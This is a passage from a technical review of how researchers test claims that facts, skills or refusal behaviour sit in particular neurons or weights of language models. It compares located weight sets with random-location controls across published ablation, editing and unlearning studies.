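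Comparing these studies cannot settle the matter, because they also differ in models, selection methods and replacement rules. A direct test would use one model, one method and one budget to select neurons for a passage, a task and a domain. It would then measure the damage to increasingly distant targets, such as a paraphrase, another item with the same template, another task in the domain and a task outside it. The results would show how far the damage spreads from each target, so the researcher could claim specificity relative to a stated comparison, for example "specific to arithmetic as opposed to grammar, but not to addition as opposed to subtraction".

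## Random locations as a control in editing and unlearning

Ablation shows what a model loses without certain neurons. Researchers also test claims about where a model stores knowledge by changing the suspected weights. They may *edit* the model so that it gives a new answer to a question, or make it *unlearn* something by training it until it no longer gives its old answer. In both cases they update only the weights picked by a selection method and freeze the rest. If the behaviour changes as intended, they often conclude that those weights store the knowledge.

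If certain weights store a fact, changing them should edit or remove it more effectively than changing others. Testing this requires a control that applies the same training to a random location of the same size.

### Why a random location is hard to beat

Unlike ablation, training searches for whatever values produce the desired behaviour, and it can often find them almost anywhere.

Suppose neuron 1 stores a fact and adds h₁v₁ to the output of its layer. Zeroing a random neuron j in the same layer removes hⱼvⱼ, which has nothing to do with the fact. But training could add this vector to vⱼ:

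δ = −(h₁/hⱼ)v₁

Neuron j's contribution then changes by hⱼδ = −h₁v₁, so the layer's output is the same as if neuron 1 had been zeroed. If neuron 1's activation is 3 and neuron j's is 2, δ is −1.5v₁.

This change would also disturb every other text on which neuron j is active, but a larger set of neurons can avoid that. Let R be a random set of k neurons, and suppose the output has to be right at m token positions. Training needs changes δⱼ such that, at every position t,

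sum over j in R of hⱼ(t)δⱼ = −h₁(t)v₁

At positions where neuron 1 is inactive, the right-hand side is zero and the output must not change. Each output coordinate gives a system of m linear equations with k unknowns. The system has an exact solution if the equations are independent, which requires k to be at least m. A random 10% of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 1,434 neurons, so it could imitate the removal of neuron 1 at up to 1,434 positions without any change to neuron 1's weights.

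A located set that easily beats random ablation may therefore only tie with random training.

### Causal tracing and editing facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether locating a fact helps to edit it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had chosen which layers to edit by *causal tracing*, which works as follows:

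1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations.
2. Add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model loses the answer.
3. Restore the original activations in a few adjacent layers and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

Hase and colleagues then edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured success as

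rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. Each edit changed one matrix of the same size, so comparing layers does much the same job as comparing random locations.

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6, the usual choice, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Facts that causal tracing located at layer 6 were no easier to edit there. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most layers.

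The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. These figures exaggerate the contrast between layer and tracing, because edits almost always worked except in the last layer. Most of the variance must come from the difference between that layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They found much the same when they located facts by zeroing representations, which is closer to ablation than tracing is.

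Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. So causal tracing might correctly show where an intact model carries a fact without helping researchers choose where to edit it.

### Truthfulness in random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared a located set of attention heads with random sets. They used Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Following earlier work, they trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones. They selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and drew 16 random sets of 16 heads each.

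They first added a fixed vector to each head's output. The vector pointed from the head's average output for false answers towards its average for true ones. Adding it to the selected heads made the model much more truthful, while adding it to random heads often had no noticeable effect. The reported p-value was 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. A randomisation test with 16 random sets can't give a p-value below 1/17 (about 0.059), so the reported one must come from a test that makes other assumptions or counts other observations.

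The comparison also favoured the selected heads. If a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, the estimate of the vector to add is mostly noise, so the random heads received worse edits. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set. In each layer, the edit adds

(a · o) Wb

to the running vector, where o is the combined output of the layer's heads, W is their output matrix, and a and b are learned vectors. The number a · o sets the strength of the edit and Wb sets its direction. To confine the edit to certain heads, they allowed b to be nonzero only for those heads.

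With trained edits, the same random sets of heads that had looked useless before were often as good as the selected heads, and both were about as good as the same training applied through all the heads.

Wang and Veitch then trained edits for 24 random heads, one at a time. Five matched the result of editing all heads together, and none of the five had an accurate classifier. If 5 in 24 heads work this well alone, a random set of 16 will include at least one such head about 98% of the time, which could explain why the random sets did so well. The other 19 heads fell short, so location mattered to some extent, but many locations worked and the classifiers did not identify them.

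The random edits were not fully local, however, because the method restricts b but not a. An edit that writes through one random head can therefore read from every head in its layer, perhaps including a selected one. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers instead of what the model writes.

### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong place

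The same control gives similar results for MLP neurons. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained two models to forget 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and keep the rest, updating only 10% of the value vectors.

A model can forget more of the target knowledge if it is allowed to lose more of its other abilities, so it is hard to compare methods using a single pair of forgetting and retention scores. Lee and colleagues blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, plotted what each blend retained against what it forgot, and took the area under the curve. They also measured forgetting at the point where the model kept 95% of its general usefulness. Higher scores are better on both measures, so −14 is better than −16.

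| How they chose the value vectors | Llama-3.1-8B: area | Llama-3.1-8B: forgetting at 95% | OLMo2-7B: area | OLMo2-7B: forgetting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (mean of three draws) | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation size | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex (gradients) | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE (weights and gradients) | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

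Random vectors did best in every column, but they needed a learning rate six times as high as vectors chosen by activation size or WAGLE did. The selected vectors may therefore affect the answers more strongly, even though using them gave no better balance between forgetting and retention.

Lee and colleagues also selected individual weights with WAGLE and again found no advantage. That test was weak because it updated 80% of the weights in each case, and two such sets share about 80% of their members by chance.

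The selection methods might simply have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves:

1. They trained each model on the 3,600 answers to keep, updating all its weights.
2. They trained it on the 400 answers to forget, updating only a random 10% of the value vectors.
3. They made it unlearn those answers by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

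The table shows the area under the curve, averaged over five seeds, for four unlearning methods.

| Unlearning method | Llama-3.1-8B: true location | Llama-3.1-8B: other location | OLMo2-7B: true location | OLMo2-7B: other location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

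Across both measures, the true location did better than random locations in 9 of 16 comparisons, and no p-value was below 0.31. An experiment of this size could miss a small advantage, but not a large one. A test on invented personal records also showed no significant advantage (p = 0.44).

The number of weights available to update helps to explain this. In Llama-3.1-8B, 10% of the value vectors contain about 188 million weights, which is a lot for suppressing 400 short answers. Lee and colleagues also trained the model to match, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of a copy that had never learned the 400 answers. Updating the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as updating the right ones, as the linear equations above would suggest.

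### Where the choice of location helped

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether further training could bring the answers back. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, they found a location that had some advantages. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and facts about which sports athletes play. They trained classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They then chose the MLP layers over which accuracy rose fastest, between layers 2 and 8, and called them the fact-lookup layers.

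The table shows the results of training different parts of a model to forget who plays basketball. The first four parts listed have the same number of weights.

| Weights trained | Basketball players, original wording | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
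| Attribution patching (a faster approximation) | 0% | 76.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The fact-lookup layers look far better than random components, but unlearning at random components removed almost nothing, even when tested with the original wording. This may be because the random control was poorly tuned. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the fact-lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing rate for the random components. Random locations may need a much higher rate, as they did in Lee and colleagues' first experiment.

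The advantage over training the whole model is also less clear than it looks. Guessing among four sports would give 25%. Scores of 11.0% and 19.6% are both below that, so neither is evidence that any knowledge remained.

Editing facts about individual athletes gives better evidence. Guo and colleagues trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Only edits to the fact-lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat edits guided by causal tracing and whole-model training by more than 40%. They also beat edits to randomly chosen MLP layers, which are a closer control because they change the same kind of component.

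Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the lost accuracy returned after edits to the fact-lookup layers, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. But in the appendix, they describe edits to random components, random MLP layers and the whole model as "competitive" with edits to the fact-lookup layers on this test. The locations found by causal tracing seem to have been unusually bad places to edit, which made the fact-lookup layers look better than they would have against the random control alone.

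Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, suggest a reason some locations help and others don't. The parts of a model that matter for a task can move during training, especially in attention layers, so a location found beforehand may soon be out of date. They trained Mistral-7B on several tasks, updating either 800 located weight matrices or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, updating either set worked better than updating the whole model, but the located set had no substantial advantage over the random one.

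For unlearning, they report the error rate on the material the model should forget. On hazardous biology questions, which they expect to depend mainly on MLP layers, it was 73.6% for the located set, 71.6% for the random set and 68.5% for the whole model. On a pattern-copying task that depends mainly on attention, the rates were 95.5%, 95.2% and 87.3%. The gap between the located and random sets is larger for biology, as their explanation predicts, but it is only 2 points.

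Chen and colleagues also trained the whole model on arithmetic, identified the important matrices in the trained model, then went back to the original model and updated only those. This improved accuracy on arithmetic and on the task they wanted to preserve. Location can therefore matter for training even when an ability's current location is a poor guide to which matrices to update, but finding those matrices this way requires a complete training run.

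### Personal data planted in known weights

A model can stop giving an answer while the weights that store it stay intact, like neuron 1 in the example above. To check for this, a researcher has to know where the knowledge is. Using an attribution method to find it would be circular, because the check would only measure agreement with that method. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided the problem by planting the knowledge, as Chang and colleagues did in their INJ benchmark, and then tested unlearning methods on it:

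1. They took 1,200 invented people, with details such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups.
2. They gave each group its own random 5% of the weights eligible for planting, with no overlap.
3. They continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Text about a person could update only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could update all weights.
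4. They applied each unlearning method to people from three of the groups and tried to preserve what the model knew about people from the other three.

Each of the six random sets could hold personal data, so there is nothing unique about where a model happens to store such facts. However, neither model memorised the data to a usable degree when each set had only 1% or 2% of the weights.

The precision score is the probability that a planted weight shows a stronger sign of unlearning than a weight outside the planted set, so 0.5 is chance. Boglioni and colleagues scored the changes in several ways and kept each method's best result. The last column shows the 1-billion-parameter model's remaining accuracy on the e-mail addresses it was meant to forget.

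| Method | What it changes | Precision, e-mail, 1B model | Range over four kinds of data and both models | E-mail tokens still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Output matrices of chosen MLP layers | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | Modules chosen by gradients | 0.500 | 0.500–0.501 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO | No chosen location | 0.515 | 0.512–0.516 | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad | Only the planted weights | 0.915 | 0.910–0.915 | 1.6% |

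SimNPO removed most of the e-mail addresses, although it changed the weights that stored them only slightly more than other weights. This is direct evidence that successful unlearning doesn't show where the knowledge was stored.

The scores near 0.5 are partly a result of how the test works. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole matrices or modules, but the planted weights are scattered at random, so every large matrix contains about the same share of them and no choice of module can help much. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the modules that these methods edited, and it was no better. Still, knowledge from ordinary training may be less scattered and easier to find. OracleGrad's high score is also a result of the test's design, because the method is given the weights to change and can't change any others.

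The results after unlearning give a better reason to care about location. Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models on other personal data, then asked them 200 times for each of 100 people's forgotten details. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many people's e-mail addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. On phone and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model. SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked the same people's driver's licence numbers, which suggests some items are hard to erase whatever the method.

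OracleGrad also did less damage than SimNPO. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad differs from the other methods in both its training objective and the weights it changes. They lack a control that restricts OracleGrad to a random set of weights of the same size. The six groups use 30% of the eligible weights, so Boglioni and colleagues could draw such a set from the other 70%. Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found no benefit from targeting the true location, but they didn't try to restore the knowledge afterwards. Combining the two experiments would show whether erasure lasts longer when the right weights are changed. This is plausible, because training other weights can suppress an answer without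 removing the stored copy, which later training can then uncover.

### What a successful edit supports

A successful edit shows that the chosen weights can influence the behaviour. It is weak evidence that they store the knowledge, because random weights often work as well. A claim of storage needs a random-location control, and three features would make that control more informative:

- **Separate tuning.** The researcher should tune the learning rate for each location. Otherwise a random location may fail only because its training was too weak.
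- **Several sizes.** Random locations should begin to fail as the number of trainable weights shrinks. If the chosen location still works at sizes where random ones fail, that is much better evidence than a success with 10% of the weights.

- **Tests of lasting erasure.** The researcher should retrain the model on related material and change the question format. Two locations may look equally good immediately after unlearning and differ on these tests.

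## How localised facts and behaviours look under stricter controls

The *knowledge-neuron thesis* is the best-known claim about where language models keep facts. It holds that a handful of MLP neurons store each fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* after experiments on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words.

### The original knowledge neurons

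The version of BERT they used has 36,864 MLP neurons. To find the few responsible for a fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, they:

1. took several prompts that express the fact and leave a blank for the answer;
2. scored every neuron on every prompt by a method called *integrated gradients*;
3. kept the neurons that scored at least 20% as high as the top one;
4. discarded those that did not recur across most of the prompts, adjusting the required share until two to five neurons per fact remained on average.

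The score of neuron i is

hᵢ × ∫₀¹ P′(αhᵢ) dα

where P(a) is the probability of the right answer when neuron i's activation is fixed at a, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral works out as

P(hᵢ) − P(0)

which is the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron alone. The method therefore selects neurons by almost the same measure as the ablation test uses afterwards, so a win over random neurons is close to guaranteed.

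Across 27,738 facts, the method found an average of 4.1 neurons per fact. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.0% of its value on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.2%. Zeroing the comparison neurons lowered it by only 1.5%.

Dai and colleagues chose those comparison neurons by activation size, not at random, using the same thresholds, which gave about four per fact. This is a stricter control than a random draw in one way, because random neurons are often inactive and these had average activations above 2 on every kind of prompt. But two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of 1.9 of their four comparison neurons, so the control covers far fewer distinct sets than the number of facts suggests.

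Only a separate editing test used truly random neurons. To replace an old answer with a new one, the researchers subtracted the old answer's word vector, t, from each knowledge neuron's value vector and added eight times the new answer's word vector, t′. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This is a weak control because editing a neuron changes the block's output by hᵢ(−t + 8t′), where hᵢ is the neuron's activation, so editing an inactive random neuron has almost no effect. Editing the highly active comparison neurons would have been a better test.

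The suppression test also lacks a cross-target control. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.2 knowledge neurons on average, so zeroing the neurons for France's capital might also lower the probability of "Dublin" for Ireland's. In the closest check, which covered whole relations, zeroing the value vectors of 20 neurons for a relation such as place of birth raised perplexity on that relation by 37% to 141%, and on other relations by 1% to 10%. This is fair evidence that the neurons are specific to a relation, but it doesn't show that any are specific to one fact.

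### A random control that counts only the direction

In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the missing random control, which they call a *reliability* test, on GPT-J. For each fact, they zeroed or doubled the neurons that Dai and colleagues' method located, did the same to an equal number of random neurons, and counted how often the answer's probability moved in the expected direction.

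| Intervention and expected direction | Located neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled, probability rises | 85.1% of facts | 72.3% of facts |
| Zeroed, probability falls | 72.4% of facts | 82.6% of facts |

Zeroing random neurons lowered the probability more often than zeroing the located ones did. Huang and colleagues conclude that the suppression test can't support a claim of localisation.

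However, counting how often the probability falls ignores how far it falls. A fall from 60% to 59.999% counts the same as a fall from 60% to 10%. If most neurons slightly raise the probability of the right answer, zeroing almost any of them will slightly lower it, and a random set will pass this test despite having almost no effect. The located neurons could have lowered the probability less often but by far more. Random sets were the right control, but the researchers needed to compare the sizes of the effects.

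### Changing the probability and changing the answer

Even a large fall in probability may leave the answer unchanged. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 60% and "Cork" 10%, a 29% cut lowers "Dublin" to about 43%, and it is still the top answer.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same selection method to grammar, using sentences in which a word like "this" or "those" has to agree with a noun. In BERT, the method traced singular words to one neuron and plural words to another. It selected the plural neuron for every tested pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". By the standards of the original work, grammatical number is at least as localised as a fact.

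Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words such as "several", raised the probability of most singular words and had little effect on words that fit either. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical, which suggests that the neuron partly tracks which words tend to appear with plural nouns. But suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy at choosing the grammatical form by only 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points in four sets of sentences.

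Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use, not knowledge. They add evidence from ROME, a method that edits one MLP matrix. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to the original prompt but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

There is good evidence that these neurons contribute only part of the decision, but whether what they store counts as knowledge depends on how consistent one expects knowledge to be. The significance tests compare each word's probability before and after suppression, so they show that removing the neuron has an effect, but not that the effect is larger than that of removing another neuron. Words that fit both singular and plural provide a useful check on specificity. Ablating random neurons as a control would probably have shown little effect, and it couldn't have answered the main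 objection that the targeted effect is too small.

Ablating more neurons can produce a much larger effect. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) studied questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They scored each neuron by how much adding its output to the running vector at that layer raised the log-probability of the right answer. For each question, they zeroed the top 100 MLP neurons and the top 200 attention neurons (single channels inside attention heads).

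Zeroing the targeted neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 99.2% in GPT2-large and 99.6% in Llama-7B, compared with 0.14% for the same number of random neurons. This is the strongest evidence for localised facts among these studies. A smaller test also makes it unlikely that the neurons' activity or weight size explains the effect. Zeroing the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons in Llama-7B lowered the average probability from 21.5% to 9.2%. Zeroing the ten most active ones left it at 22.9%, and zeroing the ten with the longest value vectors left it at 21.3%.

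But the method looks for neurons that promote the answer word, so the experiment does not show whether zeroing them removes the fact or only suppresses the word. One GPT-2 neuron it found promotes "Chile", "Finland", "Ireland" and the names of several other countries. Zeroing 300 neurons that promote "Paris" might stop the model from producing "Paris" in answer to any question. Two more controls would help: zeroing the neurons selected for another question with the same answer, and testing whether the model can still copy the answer from the prompt.

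Yu and Ananiadou also found 1,000 neurons in earlier MLP blocks whose output helps activate the attention neurons that promote the answer. Zeroing these MLP neurons lowered the answer's probability by 95% in both models, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by about 1%. The answer therefore depends on both groups, and ablation alone can't show which group stores the fact.

### The same fact in different words

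If a few neurons store a fact, a selection method should find roughly the same neurons however the prompt is worded. Huang and colleagues call this a *fidelity* test. They took 1,000 facts, had a language model reword each one four times, and compared what three methods located for the five versions.

On average, the neurons located for two versions of a fact overlapped by 37.3%. The three layers that causal tracing ranked highest overlapped by 32.7%, and the chains of components found by a method called knowledge circuits overlapped by 7.2%. The paper's introduction gives different figures, including 27.5% for neurons. The researchers consider these overlaps too low for any of the methods to have found where a fact is.

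The overlaps between neurons are still far above chance. The method located about 15 neurons per prompt in GPT-J, which has 458,752 MLP neurons, so two random sets of that size would almost never share one. Two random sets of three layers, out of 28, would overlap by about 11% on average. The test rules out one fixed set of neurons that serves every wording, but not a smaller shared core.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, took the argument further. They located neurons separately for each wording and gave every fact a consistency score:

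score = neurons located for more than one wording / neurons located for any wording

If three wordings give the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, only b recurs, so the score is 1/4. With one fixed threshold, three selection methods all classed 77% of facts in Llama-3-8B, 55% in Llama-2-7B and 42% in GPT-2 as inconsistent. These shares depend on the threshold. The significance tests between consistent and inconsistent facts add nothing, because they compare the groups on the same score the researchers used to form them.

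Their interventions are more informative. The table shows the results of erasing a fact in Llama-3-8B by zeroing the weights of neurons chosen by each of three methods. Success is scored from 0 to 1.

| Facts and neurons erased | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated facts preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, neurons for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
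| Inconsistent facts, neurons for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons that score steadily across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording barely affected the other wordings. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons belong to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. When they weakened the strongest attention links, activations fell in the neurons located for the query but changed little in neurons for other wordings and in random neurons.

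They also changed activations on a given query and compared the effects of five sets of neurons: the query's own neurons, all the neurons found for its other wordings, those common to every other wording, those that recurred across the other wordings, and a random set the same size as the query's own. For inconsistent facts, the query's own neurons had by far the largest effect. The neurons common to every other wording were bound to have a weak effect, since inconsistent facts have few or none. But the combined neurons for all the other wordings also had a considerably smaller effect than the query's own, and a shortage of neurons is unlikely to explain that. This comparison is stricter than a random control because the same method found both sets of neurons for the same fact.

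The last row of the table counts against the strongest version of their conclusion. Ablating neurons with high and steady scores across wordings could erase some facts in other wordings without much damage, and no such neurons should exist if localisation depended only on the query. However, the selection seems to have used the same wordings as the test, so new wordings would make a fairer test.

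Low overlap could also mean that the model holds interchangeable copies of a fact, but the 2025 experiments fit separate routes for different wordings better. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, report "degenerate" knowledge neurons, meaning that different neurons can store the same fact. If the model could use any copy for any wording, it could still answer one wording after the neurons for that wording were zeroed. In the 2025 experiments, zeroing those neurons impaired answers to that wording and largely spared answers to the others. However, some of the located neurons may process the wording and store no part of the fact.

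### Shared skills

Huang and colleagues argue that neurons can't be assigned to single facts but do carry skills shared by many examples. In one experiment, they asked a model either to answer a sum or to write Python code for it. The neurons identified for two prompts with the same sum but different instructions overlapped by 15.6%. Across all 1,000 prompts with the same instruction, the overlap was still 7.3% for one instruction and 8.6% for the other, which is high for so many sets of neurons.

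They then averaged integrated-gradient scores over whole datasets and selected the neurons with extreme averages. When they split the GSM8K mathematics problems in half, the Llama-2-7B neurons selected using each half overlapped by 96.4%.

The 96.4% for skills and the 37.3% for facts aren't fairly comparable. The skill test averaged scores over 800 GSM8K problems in each half, which removes much of the noise that makes scores on single prompts differ. The fact test compared one prompt with another. An equivalent fact test would split hundreds of wordings of one fact into two halves, average the scores in each half, and compare the results. The original knowledge-neuron method also combined prompts for each fact, though far fewer.

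Zeroing the skill neurons in Llama-2-7B lowered the average score on mathematics, emotion recognition and code by 7.4 points, compared with 0.1 points for an equal number of random neurons. But the intact model already scored 0% on GSM8K, so ablation couldn't lower that score or show that the model needed these neurons for mathematics.

The same paper includes a cross-target test, which the neurons mostly fail. The figures below are drops, in points, for Llama-2-7B. The IMDb task is to tell whether a film review is positive.

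| Neurons zeroed | Emotion recognition | IMDb reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for mathematics | 16 | 37 | 4.2 |
| Selected for emotion recognition | 14 | 36 | 5.8 |
| Selected for code | 16 | 2.6 | 8.0 |

Ablating the mathematics neurons harmed emotion recognition slightly more than ablating the emotion neurons did. The specificity gap is −2 points for emotion and only 3 for code. The neuron sets for the two mathematics datasets overlapped by 92%, but those for the two sentiment datasets overlapped by 43%, hardly more than the 40% between emotion recognition and mathematics. Huang and colleagues attribute this last overlap to abilities that both tasks need, such as handling multiple-choice questions. That is plausible, but it means that the neurons are not specific to the skill in the dataset's name.

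They also fine-tuned the located neurons alone. After one pass through the data, the model scored 24.5% on GSM8K, compared with 0% when they trained a random set of the same size. With larger sets and five passes, it scored 25.8% with the located neurons and 24.3% with the random ones. They used the same learning rate for both sets, although random locations may need a higher one, as Lee and colleagues found for unlearning. The located neurons were efficient to train, but the model could learn the task just as well without them, reaching 25.4% after one pass when the researchers zeroed those neurons and trained everything else.

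### Refusal through two almost separate sets

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose removal would make a chatbot refuse more harmful requests. They define a neuron as one row of any attention or MLP weight matrix, so zeroing it removes one output of that matrix. They used a stricter random control and then compared two successful methods.

They measured how strongly the model favoured openings such as "Unfortunately" over openings such as "Sure", on 64 harmful prompts and 64 matched harmless ones. They then:

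1. estimated how much each row pushed the model towards compliance, on both kinds of prompt;
2. ranked highest the rows that did so mainly on harmful prompts;
3. lowered the rank of rows that mattered for ordinary text;
4. zeroed the top rows and tested the model on 500 new prompts of each kind.

The estimates came from integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network and divides the final score among the units that produced it. The control zeroed random rows, as many in each layer as in the LRP set. The table shows refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

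| Type of harmful request | Rows zeroed | LRP rows | Random rows: mean of three sets | Random rows: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 38.6% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 36.0% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The LRP rows beat every random set for every type of request. With only three random sets, the p-value for any one type can't be below 0.25. If the five types were independent, the probability of five wins by chance would be about 0.001, but the selected sets for some types overlap, so this figure is too low. The unedited model refused 48.8% of hateful requests, so zeroing random rows reduced refusal. The gain from the LRP rows is therefore 54 points over random rows but only 33 over the unedited model.

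The random control also can't show what kind of refusal the edit produces. The edit raised refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful from 30% to between 57% and 88%. In the edit for medical and legal requests, zeroing 10% of the rows cut the school mathematics score to about zero. Random sets of the same size produced almost no refusals, so general damage alone doesn't explain them, but the edit is far from specific. Zeroing the most active rows lowered refusal of hateful requests to 12.4%, so activity doesn't explain the refusals either.

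The rows ranked highest by integrated gradients also installed refusal. In all four models tested, only 3% to 6% of the rows that either method put in its top 1% were chosen by both. For two random sets of that size, the overlap would be 0.5%.

An invented example shows how both methods can work while random rows fail. Suppose a model has 100,000 rows, 5,000 of them promote compliance with harmful requests, and zeroing any 500 of those 5,000 is enough to cause refusal. If each method independently picks 500 of the 5,000, the two sets will share about 50 rows, or about 5% of the distinct rows in the two sets combined. A random set of 500 from the whole model will contain only about 25 of the 5,000 and will fail to cause refusal.

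The random control therefore shows that working sets are rare, but it does not show that only one exists. If refusal had a single location, a set that missed most of it should fail. Eswar and colleagues draw the same conclusion and do not claim that either set is necessary or unique.

Removing either set was enough to change the model's behaviour, so this kind of redundancy is not duplicate storage. In Llama-3.1-8B, LRP tends to select from late layers and integrated gradients from early ones, so the sets may lie at different points along one pathway.

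Another possibility is that the few shared rows cause most of the effect. A researcher could test this by zeroing only the rows that one method selected and the other did not. Eswar and colleagues made this kind of comparison for general language ability and found that rows selected only by LRP carried a strong signal. For refusal, their argument depends on how small the overlap is.

### Is a group of neurons unique?

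Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, directly tested alternatives within a selected group of neurons. The study began with a demonstration by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in which removing 18 neurons changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 91%.

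Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 MLP neurons, because 12 neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets and a researcher can test them all. The outcome was the *margin*, meaning the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen alternative. The experiments used four interventions at the last token of the prompt:

- zero ablation;
- mean ablation, with averages from a separate set of prompts;
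- resampling, which copies the activations from a different question;
- patching, which copies them from a chosen question that points to the alternative answer, so it is a counterfactual intervention.

Qwen3-0.6B was tested on two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The selected neurons' individual effects were nearly additive, and the group's effect carried over to reworded and new questions.

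But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from their average of only 0.12. The model needed a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and the experiment showed no sign that they carried information about any particular city. A random control could not have revealed this, because it tests only whether the neurons matter.

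The second experiment used chains of two facts in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. For example, the model had to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz patched in activations from a question that asks only who the main character is (Simba). If the margin falls by more than 100%, the model now prefers "Simba" to "Scar".

| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
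|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flips with selected neurons patched | 10 of 11 chains | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answer flips with random neurons patched | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
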